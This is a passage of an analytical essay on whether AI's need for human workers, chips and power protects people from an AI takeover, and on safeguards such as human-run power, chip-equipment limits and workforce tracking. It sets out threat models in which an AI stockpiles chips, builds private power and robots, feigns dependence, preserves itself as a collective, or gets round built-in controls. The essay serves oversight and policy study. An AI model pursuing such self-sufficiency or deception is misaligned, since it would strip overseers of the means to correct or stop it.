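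If the AI ran only a tenth of its chips at a time, each chip lasted six years in use, and stored chips did not age, the stock would last about 60 years. Real chips would deteriorate in storage and other parts would fail too, but the AI might still have decades to build a crude chip factory. At the start, it would need only a good enough chance of finishing the factory in time.

This answers the part of AI Impacts' argument about chips, but the grid would fail long before the chips did, so the AI would need its own power supply and robots to maintain it. A small AI would need very little power. In the extreme case, the AI could be a single capable system on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots that salvage parts from empty buildings. Each robot or working chip they built would make the next one easier to build.

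Such a plan needs very few robots, but they would have to be versatile enough to handle nearly every kind of repair in places nobody had prepared for them, and to repair each other. Today's robots are nowhere near this, since even the best language models could not get laundry into a washing machine in Artificial Analysis' simulation. If robots become that versatile, though, a patient AI might accept starting again from a small base, and could then risk losing people while human-built industry was still far from automatic. The number of workers in today's stack may therefore overstate how much AI's dependence on people protects them.

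### A different technology

Yudkowsky's objection goes further, since he expects a sufficiently capable AI to bypass human industry altogether. His usual example is molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that could copy themselves from common materials. A commenter on the forum version of the AI Impacts essay raises the less exotic possibility that an AI, or people using one, might find a much simpler way to make computer hardware. With either technology, q could be high even while robots were few and every power station was fully staffed.

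If this is possible, it defeats most of the argument for restraint. Practising would be harder to spot, because a small laboratory attracts less attention than a chip factory. People would also get no warning from a fall in the number of workers required, since that number could stay in the tens of millions until the new technology worked.

Living cells show that microscopic machines can reproduce, but not that an AI could design suitable new ones quickly or build computers from them. Yudkowsky relies on theoretical work about what physics allows, which leaves open how many experiments an AI would need. AI systems have recently solved famous problems in mathematics, where they can check a proof without physical experiments. But new materials and machines have to work in the physical world, and failed experiments take time. Someone who expects intelligence to replace most of those experiments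 will see less safety in an AI's dependence on people than someone who expects years of trial and error. No example yet shows which expectation is right.

### AIs that would accept their own destruction

The argument that needing people restrains an AI applies only to an AI that wants to continue existing. AI Impacts accepts this, but adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. More resources help with nearly any long-term goal, but an AI that cares only about its present task has little use for control of the world.

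This answer covers many cases, but people sometimes kill others and themselves, and AI Impacts says that AI might do something similar. An AI might also have an aim it could achieve before the power failed. And an AI could survive without all of its copies. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of one AI don't mind being shut down, because it happens all the time in their work, but the collective tries to preserve itself. Such a collective could sacrifice many copies, though it would still need some hardware to survive.

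An AI that destroys itself by mistake seems more worrying than one that does so deliberately. In the model, an AI acts on what it believes q to be. If it believes q is 0.9 when the true value is 0.1, it attacks, and both sides probably lose. A commenter on the forum version compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In their example, a fairly weak AI plays the part of a villain without thinking ahead and does terrible damage, then later needs maintenance that nobody is left to provide.

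This kind of disaster could come earlier than the others, because the AI would need to be capable of great harm but wouldn't need to be able to plan for its own upkeep. AI agents already make business decisions without foreseeing the consequences, as the San Francisco shop's AI manager did with its staff's leave. Such mistakes are nowhere near catastrophic, but they are a reason not to assume that an AI will always understand what it depends on.

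### Could people stop work?

If an AI needs people, they can threaten to stop working. Thompson argues that this threat could restrain even an AI strong enough to steal whatever it likes, because it can't steal goods that nobody has made yet. In this version of the model, people produce only what they need for themselves until the AI pays in advance. If trade is worth 5 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 2 (illustrative values again), the AI pays as long as it values later delivery at least 40% as much as immediate delivery.

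Thompson treats humanity as a single player, but real people would first have to notice that something was wrong. *AI 2027* shows how hard that might be. The company's researchers see several warning signs about Agent-5's predecessor, but each could have an innocent explanation, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The committee can see that stopping would put the company's lead at risk, but it can't be sure that continuing would be dangerous.

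The people an AI depends on would then have to agree to stop work. Everyone would benefit from restraining the AI, but the losses would fall on the workers, firms and countries that stopped first, and rivals that carried on might gain. The concentration of the chip industry makes this problem a little easier. If ASML stopped work completely, nobody could get new extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, whether or not other companies joined in. But existing machines would keep running for a while, and existing chips for years.

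Threatening to strike against an AI has a general weakness, because the stoppages that would hurt the AI quickly would hurt people quickly too. If power workers went on strike, data centres would lose their normal supply at once, but so would hospitals, water pumps and the phone networks that the strikers used to organise. A strike by chip workers would do far less harm to the public, but the AI would have years to break it, find replacements or build robots. Workers at the data centres could target the AI more precisely, but by the time such a strike was needed, hospitals and banks might depend on those data centres as much as they do on electricity.

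People and the AI would therefore need each other, and the outcome would depend partly on who could hold out longer. People need food and water within days. An AI can stay on a disk without power, although it then needs someone to switch it back on. People might also become attached to the AI. In the scenario, officials feel that losing access to Agent-5 would be like having to work without a laptop and losing their best friend. An AI that could direct unskilled workers through earpieces could also easily replace strikers, even without robots.

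Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model from political science, in which war destroys things both sides want, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. An AI's dependence on people should make a deal easier to reach. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, an AI expects only 5% of the prize from fighting, so it should accept any reliable offer of more than that. With q = 0.9, it would want at least 45%.

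Goldstein says deals fail when the two sides disagree about who would win or when the balance of power is changing. Both problems are likely here. Neither side would know q with any confidence, and an AI that needs people less every year can't easily convince them that it will keep its promises once it doesn't need them at all. People would therefore have a reason to act early, and the AI a reason to look more dependent than it was. Saklakov similarly concludes that if an AI would lose nothing by attacking, people who understood its incentives would try to shut it down first, so there could be no stable peace.

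Goldstein limits this analysis to AIs with roughly human levels of power. People don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill, because the ants can't do them any real harm. An AI far stronger than people might still have to bargain with them if it needed their work, but only if they could withhold it.

### Extinction and takeover

An AI that needs people has a much stronger reason not to kill them all than not to rule them. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied three ways AI might cause human extinction: nuclear war, a pandemic and deliberate changes to the climate. According to The Sociable, RAND concluded that in each case the AI would need to be able to survive and operate without human maintainers. It would also need to aim at extinction, have access to important physical systems, and be able to persuade or deceive people. In the Scientific American article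 *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND's Michael Vermeer says he regards pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI doom.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI could take over first and learn to survive without people later. Once people had lost control, they would probably not regain it, and the AI could have billions of years to carry out its plans. This objection is sound, so RAND's third requirement bears more on when extinction could happen than on whether it could.

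Dependence also wouldn't protect everyone in the meantime. If the required workforce were 30 million, an AI would need fewer than one in every 250 people alive today, plus those who fed, housed and looked after them. It would have a practical reason to keep those people alive, but not necessarily anyone else.

An AI that needed nobody would not necessarily kill people. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. The commenter guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one in a trillion, and sees a greater danger that an AI expanding as fast as possible would ruin the human habitat without particularly aiming to. An AI that relied on human workers would have a selfish reason to preserve the farms and clean air they need, but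 it would lose that reason once machines could replace them.

A fall in AI's dependence on people would therefore warn only that one obstacle to a takeover was weakening. In the model, it raises q, which matters most when c/p is below 1 and q is close to c/p. If the AI would almost certainly lose a conflict, or already gets most of what it wants by cooperating, q could reach 1 without making an attack worthwhile. A fall in dependence would also not show whether an AI wanted power. And if AI still needed millions of people, a takeover in which they kept working would still be possible.

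It might be more informative to look at who is reducing AI's dependence on people. Cotra suggests that an AI trying to take over in the near future would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, which people could watch for. An AI that secretly arranged its own power supply would be much more alarming than a company that bought robots to save on wages. But people would see this warning sign only if the AI had to act without permission. In *AI 2027*, the AI never has to build robots in secret, because the American and Chinese governments want them too.

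## Would people keep any bargaining power?

People could lose control of their future even if no AI sought power. Companies might replace their workers, and governments their clerks and soldiers, because machines cost less. Employers and rulers now have to take some account of ordinary people because they need people's work, taxes and military service. If machines supplied all of that, people would have much less to bargain with.

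### Comparative advantage

The economic principle of comparative advantage is a well-known reason to expect people to stay useful. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a robot can assemble 100 circuit boards or clean 20 solar panels in an hour, while a person can assemble one board or clean two panels. The robot's owner gives up five boards for each panel the robot cleans, while the person gives up only half a board for each panel she cleans. If the owner pays her two boards per panel, she earns four boards an hour instead of making one, and the owner gives up four boards for two clean panels instead of ten.

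This example has only one robot, so its time is scarce. Once the owner can buy more robots, he will pay a person no more than another robot would cost for the same work. If a robot costs $10 an hour to run, it cleans a panel for 50 cents, so the person's two panels are worth $1. Cleaning is still her best option, because the one board she could assemble instead would sell for 10 cents. The principle guarantees that she gains something by trading, but not that she earns enough to live on.

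Binder estimates that robots and computing power could replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage. For somebody who earns $30 an hour, that is $2.40, or about $4,800 a year for full-time work, which is less than a third of the official American poverty line for one person. This replacement cost would limit wages only for work that machines do equally well, and some customers might pay more for a human nurse or singer. Manufactured goods would also become cheaper, so $4,800 would buy more of them.

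Wages might give little warning of such a fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models work as tasks of differing complexity, and finds that once machines can do all of them, workers can earn no more than the machines that could replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) plots a similar path, in which wages first grow and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages during a robot boom would therefore be poor evidence that people would remain valuable.

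People might keep an advantage in coordinating work. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker with the same abilities as the AI earns what it costs to rent one machine. People who are good enough at coordination can earn more than that, even if the AI far exceeds them in every field, because a good coordinator makes a whole team of AIs more productive. However, in one illustration where the AI becomes three times as competent but no better at coordination, human coordinators keep their jobs, people whose strength is production lose theirs, and the wages of both groups fall. AI companies would also have a strong incentive to train their systems to coordinate.

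### Land and energy

Cheap manufacturing does little to lower the price of things that machines also need. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities harder to afford even as the economy as a whole grows richer. Entertainment might be nearly free at the same time.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land might produce 20 kilowatts on average, or about $5,000 worth of electricity a year at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Before the cost of the panels, that is slightly more than the $4,800 wage, most of which the worker would need for other things. Builders would probably use deserts first, so they might not compete for farmland until the machine economy had grown several times over, which would take only a few years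 if it doubled every year.

*Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a forecaster who guesses that human wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125. The forecast covers only wages, so people with savings or a state pension could still live well.

### Giving AIs legal rights

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are more hopeful about trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they propose protecting people by giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Without such rights, they argue, people and AIs may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Enforceable contracts would let the two sides trade repeatedly, so each would lose future trade by starting a fight. They argue,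 partly from comparative advantage, that AIs would still find human work worth buying.

An AI might gain little from hiring people. If a robot could do a job for $2.40 an hour and a person accepted $2, hiring the person would save the AI 40 cents an hour, or about $800 a year. The saving would shrink as robots became cheaper. If the AI could earn $5,000 a year from the land that fed the person, it would gain more by taking the land than by hiring the person, provided nobody could stop it.

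In 2024, Yudkowsky made a similar objection to arguments from comparative advantage, pointing out that comparative advantage did not save horses from slaughter once cars had replaced them. The comparison is a little unfair to Salib and Goldstein, since horses could not own land or go to court. But legal rights protect people only while somebody can enforce them against the AI.

However, an AI with the legal right to own property can accumulate it, and Kulveit and colleagues count AIs that effectively own themselves among the ways people could lose economic power. Legal rights for AIs might therefore reduce the risk of violent conflict but make people more likely to lose influence gradually.

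### What rulers need from people

Kulveit and colleagues call this loss "gradual disempowerment". They argue that people influence large institutions deliberately, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, and also because institutions can't function without human work and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending now makes up about 70% of GDP. Businesses mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend.

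States depend on people too. A government that relies on taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and help them prosper. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while a crowd overthrows it. Officials and judges can apply a harsh law leniently.

AI could take over all of this work without any plot. A ministry might buy an AI system to save money, and an army might buy one because a rival had done so. Companies that insisted on keeping people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Ideologies could also become more dangerous, because AI systems could keep spreading them without human followers. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them.

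Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, housing or basic freedoms. They argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would only shift the problem, because citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue.

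Drago and Laine call much the same danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to serve their people badly. In their view, powerful organisations look after people who can earn them money or threaten their hold on power. If a government gets its revenue from AI, a school that trains workers no longer pays for itself.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. By comparison, oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Binder also compares automated countries to oil states and adds that a country with few people but a large automated industry could become much stronger militarily than a populous country without such an industry.

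### The evidence from oil states

Not all oil states treat their people badly. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and both were ruled by autocrats who had come to power decades earlier. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

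Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend on welfare according to the threats they see to their own survival. If so, robot soldiers and police could do more harm than AI revenue, because they would remove a ruler's reason to fear the public.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

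Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, analysed the same data and found that from 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil production did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only larger producers as oil states, the difference was fivefold.

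Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or forced them to accept worse terms. If AI companies likewise keep most of their profits, governments will still need other taxpayers, as many oil-producing countries did before the 1970s. But the companies could then become powerful enough to pressure governments.

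*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* examines 36 countries whose oil production fell for at least ten years. Ten years after production peaked, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries and to their own earlier trends.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are more sceptical. They find that any political resource curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the evidence for it there disappears when they correct for survivorship bias. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democracies while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

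Established democracies seem to cope fairly well with resource wealth. Blattman quotes a study by Caselli and Tesei in which resource windfalls had no political effect in democracies but made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares 12 countries that found a lot of oil with combinations of similar countries that did not. The discoveries mostly harmed democracy in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, now has a public investment fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that oil has not fundamentally changed politics in Guyana, a much newer producer.

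Together, these studies provide reasonable evidence that oil money helps some autocracies survive, but little evidence that it destroys strong democracies. That counts against the idea that AI revenue alone would turn every country into an oil state. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, officials and oil workers, so research on oil can't test what would happen if a government needed none of them.

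### Shares, votes and loyal AIs

Somebody who owns part of the machine economy doesn't need a wage. But an investor who spends half of the returns, like a country that consumes half of its output, falls behind one who reinvests everything. If the two investors start with equal shares and the economy can grow at 0.8 a year, after ten years the one who spends is about 55 times richer than at the start and can spend 55 times as much, but owns less than 2% of their combined wealth. That investor has lost power relative to the other but lives very comfortably, and will continue to as long as the law protects small owners from large ones.

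Many people would start with no shares. A government could give its citizens some, but Drago and Laine expect states to find it hard to extend such payments to foreigners, so countries without AI companies might get very little. They also think the first owners could keep their advantage permanently, because those owners could buy as much talent as they wanted and nobody could overtake them by working harder.

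People keep their votes when they stop working, and governments pay pensions to retired people. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose all their influence as soon as they lost their jobs. But an election removes a government only if officials, police and soldiers accept the result, and courts also rely on them to enforce rulings. If AI did those jobs, whether elections and rulings took effect would depend on whose orders it followed.

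Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kulveit and colleagues leave out people's resistance to losing influence. In their account, each loss of influence makes the next one easier. Jedlička expects people who foresee this to organise against it, and thinks the resulting conflict could disrupt society before the technology does. This is a persuasive objection to the idea that people's influence would decline smoothly, but resistance does not always succeed. Strikes are most effective while employers still need the strikers, so people who waited until machines had replaced them would have lost one of their best ways to resist.

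AIs that faithfully served ordinary people could also help. A voter's AI could read a thousand-page bill and point out the clause that would hurt her, or help her find others who objected to it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because every AI could follow its instructions while society drifted away from what people wanted. A company's AI might loyally lobby against the voter's interests. Her AI would help her most if it were about as capable as the company's, but the company could probably afford a better one.

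### Machines that make machines

An AI that serves people well might also build successors that don't. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models this with competing firms whose machines make both consumer goods and more machines. The supply of electricity is fixed, and people decide how much each machine gets. The software has one setting, h, the number of copies a machine makes of itself before it starts on consumer goods. The best value is 1, because the machine then replaces itself and uses the rest of its electricity to make consumer goods. Occasionally an error creates a machine with a different h, and people can't rewrite its software.

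If buyers understand every machine's software perfectly, the market can keep greedy machines, those with h above 1, from spreading. These machines sell for nothing, so a firm that has one loses money if it supplies enough electricity for extra copies.

If buyers can't tell which machines use more of their electricity to copy themselves, firms give those machines as much electricity as any other, and their descendants gradually take over. In the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines, and people get no consumer goods. People could still unplug the machines, but no single firm has a reason to unplug a machine that looks like the rest.

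The most surprising result is that when buyers have a good but imperfect measure of how many copies a machine makes, a variant that makes slightly too many can spread even though one that makes more dies out. Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 10% of the normal number, small errors are more common than large ones (a triangular distribution), and buyers scrap any machine with a reading above the range for normal machines. They catch a variant that makes 5% too many copies 12.5% of the time, so it multiplies by 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, in each generation and dies out. But they catch a variant that makes 1% too many only 0.5% of the time, so it multiplies by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and doubles its numbers in about 140 generations.

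Ely and Szentes prove that some slightly greedy variant can always spread in this way unless the measure is perfect. The only stable outcome is again one with no consumer goods. But the proof assumes that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1% variant 5% of the time. Its numbers would then be multiplied by only 0.96, and it would die out.

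The model also leaves out several defences. Engineers can check a digital copy against the original and correct software that behaves badly. People would probably notice long before consumer goods ran out, and a government could step in even if no single firm had a reason to. *The Selfish Machine* raises a broader objection, that people choose which AIs to reproduce and can favour obedient ones, as breeders do with animals. It accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision and competing with each other could be a grave danger. That danger would grow if AI-run firms did most of the buying, because those firms would then choose which machines to copy.

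## Could people keep AI dependent on purpose?

Designers can keep machines from multiplying freely by making their reproduction depend on something people supply. Engineers worked out several ways to do this decades ago, mostly because they feared molecular machines that could copy themselves from common materials and spread like bacteria. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public set of safety rules for such machines, which Freitas and Merkle helped write. One of the main rules is that an artificial replicator must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.

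### Dependence by design

The simplest way to keep a machine dependent is to leave out an ability it needs. Freitas and Merkle describe gut bacteria from which engineers removed the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacteria get thymidine from the gut and die within 72 hours outside it. A machine is similarly dependent if it has to import a part it can't make, called a vitamin part, and its designer can choose one that doesn't exist in nature. The method fails if the machine builds up a stockpile, finds another supplier or learns to make the part. An AI, unlike a bacterium, could look up how to make it.

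Another method is to keep the instructions outside the machine. Von Neumann's machine carries a tape that describes it. In the "broadcast architecture", the machine has no tape, and a central computer sends it one instruction at a time. If the computer stops sending, the machine stops building. This design also makes each machine smaller and simpler, and lets the operator switch all of them to a new product at once. Freitas and Merkle call it "inherently safe", especially when the central computer is large and under direct human control. But it guarantees only that the machines depend on whoever runs that computer, which could be an AI.

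Designers can also limit how often a machine copies itself. A counter can cut the machine's power after a fixed number of copies, or a clock can disable copying after an expiry date. Freitas and Merkle point out that limiting the number of generations is not enough without also limiting how many copies each machine makes. If each machine makes 1,000 copies, the third generation has a billion machines, but if each makes only two, ten generations produce 2,046 descendants in total.

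The counter also has to be copied correctly. The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting a machine's plans so that any copying error scrambles them. This would stop a faulty machine from passing on a broken counter, but it would not stop somebody who had the key. Built-in limits have also been tried in living things. According to Freitas and Merkle, researchers had only limited success with "terminator" technology, which was meant to stop genetically modified crops from spreading their genes.

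These safeguards work best against accidents. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most built-in controls. He has people such as terrorists in mind. The problem would be worse if the adversary were the AI that ran the machines, since it would know their design and could work continuously on getting round the controls.

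### Required by law or required in fact

A government could try to apply the same idea to a whole industry by requiring people to staff every control room. That would preserve jobs but might not keep AI dependent. If robots able to do the work stood idle nearby, the AI would need the staff only while somebody enforced the law. The AI would pass Cotra's test because it could carry on if the staff died.

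People stay necessary only if the machines that could replace them don't exist or are too few to matter. An effective limit therefore has to stop companies from building those machines in large numbers. Even then, it would give only partial protection, because an AI that took control might keep human workers in their jobs.

### Human-run power

Cutting the power is the quickest way to stop an AI. Suppose the United States kept 400,000 people to run and repair its grid, at $150,000 each per year. That would cost $60 billion a year, or about 0.2% of the economy, and companies already pay most of it. The cost would rise if the machine economy grew. After ten doublings, the machine economy would use about 1,000 times as much power, and 400,000 people could not maintain that much equipment. The country would have to restrict growth or leave people in control of only a few steps, such as authorising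 the supply.

Those few steps could still give people control if the system switched off by default. Freitas and Merkle quote a rule from BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting contest, that a robot must cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its operator's signal. A data centre could similarly shut down unless people renewed its authorisation every day. An AI would then need people to keep renewing the authorisation, so preventing them from interfering would not be enough. But an administrative mistake could also shut the data centre down, so hospitals and banks that relied on it would press for exemptions.

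The most likely breach is a data centre with its own power supply and robots to maintain it. The power supply would be easy to find, because a gas plant needs fuel and a large solar farm is visible from the air. But companies have ordinary reasons to build private power supplies, so inspectors would also have to check whether people or robots did the repairs. If a site still used the grid, people could cut it off within minutes, leaving it with only its backup generators. They could no longer do this once the private supply and the robots were working, so they would have to respond during construction, which might take a year or two. A small AI running on a few solar panels would be much harder to find.

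### Chip-making equipment

Lithography machines are the closest thing in AI production to a vitamin part, meaning a part that a self-reproducing machine can't make for itself. People could keep assembling and repairing them even if robots did everything else. Suppose a machine economy starts with 100 units of chip-making equipment, and people supply 20 more each year. If nothing wears out, it has 300 units after ten years. If the equipment doubled every year instead, it would have more than 100,000.

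This limit would have almost no downside at first, because people make the equipment now. Later it would prevent most of the growth in computing that would otherwise be possible, along with any medicines or inventions that growth would have produced.

It would be fairly easy to notice someone breaching the limit by copying ASML's machines. ASML relies on thousands of suppliers, so anyone copying its machines would have to place unusual orders for lasers and optics. Inspectors would be much less likely to notice a completely new way of making chips. The limit would also do little to stop someone content with older chips, which don't need ASML's most advanced machines.

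People would probably have years to respond, since anyone copying chip-making machines would have to build them, install them and then get a manufacturing process to work. But controls on chip-making equipment would also take years to have an effect. Even if every chip factory closed, about half of the existing chips would still be working three years later. Controlling the equipment is therefore a good way to slow the growth of an AI population, but not to stop an attack.

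### Factories that build all their own machinery

A ban on self-reproducing factories would be hard to write, even though it seems like the most direct limit. Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build another like itself. Few factories would meet that definition, because industry reproduces as a network, which could keep reproducing while each site in it remained legal.

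Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, describes this loophole. Each automatic factory has to stay within its own area, but the network can expand without limit. The factories keep using up resources after a war because people have no way to tell them it is over.

An effective ban would have to cover the whole network and require at least one essential input that machines don't make. Eric Drexler, who did much to popularise molecular nanotechnology, calls a system that can copy itself only with such an input "autoproductive". A blacksmith, for example, can use a set of tools to make a second set, but the tools can't do anything without the blacksmith.

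The cost of keeping AI dependent varies with how much people have to supply. If machines make 90% of each copy, a ton of imported parts is enough for 10 tons of machinry, and if they make 99%, it is enough for 100. A ban on machines making the last 1% might therefore cost little at first. But a small smuggled shipment would also be enough to build a lot of machinery, and a company that could legally make 99% of its machinery might need only one more plant to make the rest.

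Inspectors who looked at one site at a time might see nothing wrong until that plant opened. They would need records of what every site supplied to the others. The Foresight guidelines say something similar on a smaller scale, that replicating systems should generate audit trails.

The faster the machines multiplied, the less time people would have after a breach. The table shows how long an illegal machine industry would take to grow as large as today's world industry if nobody interfered.

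| Starting size | Doubling every year | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of world industry | 6.6 years | 2.2 years | 106 days |
| 0.1% of world industry | 10 years | 3.3 years | 159 days |

The last column uses Binder's theoretical limit for energy supply, so it is an extreme case. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a modern industrial park or machine shop would take months to a year to copy itself, and that a millionfold expansion, or 20 doublings, would take 2 to 20 years. Molecular machines that copied themselves every 1,000 seconds would expand that much in less than six hours. (Their book gives the figure as about two and a half days, apparently by mistake.) People would have to keep anyone from building the first such machine.

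An industry with 1% of the world's factories could hardly stay secret. At that size, a government openly refusing to accept the limit is more likely than a secret breach.

### Countries that refuse

Binder expects restraint to fail because countries compete with each other. If the United States gives up automated factories and China doesn't, China will soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both countries agree to stop, they will still have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI. A two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and Binder expects much of that advantage to carry over into weapons.

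The disadvantage depends on how tight the limit is. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows at 0.8 a year. If a limit reduces the other's growth to 0.7, that country has about 61% of its rival's output after five years. If the limit halves its growth to 0.4, it has only 14%. A country might accept the first loss for safety, but it would be unlikely to accept the second unless its rivals did the same.

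A mild limit would also become tighter over time. If people had to do a fixed 1% of the work, the amount they did would have to grow as fast as the factories, like the lunar factory's imports. They could keep up for long only by handing more of their work to machines, which would defeat the purpose of the limit.

Jacobstein raised a similar objection to strict controls on nanotechnology, arguing that only the countries that followed the rules would fall behind, and that a 99.99% effective ban could still fail because of the other 0.01%. Jacobstein notes that the international treaty on biological weapons did not stop large-scale violations, while cooperation on nuclear weapons has partly worked. One difference is that nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to get, while molecular machines could be made largely of carbon, which is available everywhere.

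In this respect, advanced chips are more like nuclear material than carbon, because only a handful of companies can make them or the equipment needed to make them. A country that refused a limit would still need those companies' products. This is a good answer to Binder if the limit is on chip-making equipment, but not if it is on power, because most countries can build their own power stations.

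The concentration of chip-making might make a limit workable for some years, but it gives little reason to expect the limit to last indefinitely. A country that could not buy the equipment would have a strong reason to develop its own, probably with AI's help, and could use older chips in the meantime. The governments of the countries where these companies operate would also have to cooperate, and some of them might be the keenest to race ahead.

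### What laws and proposals cover

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The article names two: the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of dangerous capabilities. Neither account mentions self-replication, but neither lists all six traits, so it could still be one of them.

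The summary's definition of superintelligence also includes AI systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some self-sufficient AIs would meet that definition, but so could an AI that still depends on human workers.

Representative Brad Sherman has proposed measures that explicitly address self-replication. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have Congress declare that the government should work with leading AI companies on research into controlling self-replication, self-preservation and AI systems' ability to set their own goals. This declaration would not be binding. The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the Office of Rep. Sherman, describes a stronger proposal, a programme at the US standards agency NIST to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it.

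Chinese and Western scientists at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed a red line against AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. The introductory text of the European Union's AI Act also mentions self-replicating models as a risk, though that part of the law creates no duties of its own.

These measures apply to AI systems, and an AI that copies itself to another server has not built any hardware. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. That would limit one part of the stack, whether people or robots did the building. None of the provisions described here would limit how much of its own machinery an automated factory could make.

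Freitas and Merkle wanted governments to ban physical replicators that were not inherently safe. In 2003 the US House of Representatives voted for a study of safeguards for nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

### Counting the people AI still needs

Governments could track the required workforce without banning anything. If it fell in one factory, the owner might only have bought better robots, but if it fell at every step of the stack, that would suggest AI was getting close to self-sufficiency. Tracking it would not slow a country's growth, so Binder's objection to restraint hardly applies.

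Existing statistics come out too slowly for this. The US Census Bureau runs the survey behind Binder's input-output tables only every five years, and the tables take so long to prepare that the 2017 set is still the latest. An economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold between surveys.

The Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* describes a bill that would make certain companies and federal agencies report AI's effects on jobs, including layoffs, to the Department of Labor every quarter. Quarterly reports would be frequent enough, but layoff counts don't show whether a plant could run without its remaining workers. The department would also have to ask how many people could leave before production stopped, how soon it would stop, and how long it would take to train replacements.

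Chip factories and their equipment suppliers would be a good place to start, because a few companies do so much of the work. Many are outside the United States, so the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments would need to collect the same figures. Energy regulators could collect them for power stations and the grid. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of a 2025 Senate bill, says the bill calls for proposals to monitor hardware and cloud inputs continuously. Such monitoring might reveal whether somebody was stockpiling enough chips to last for years without a chip factory.

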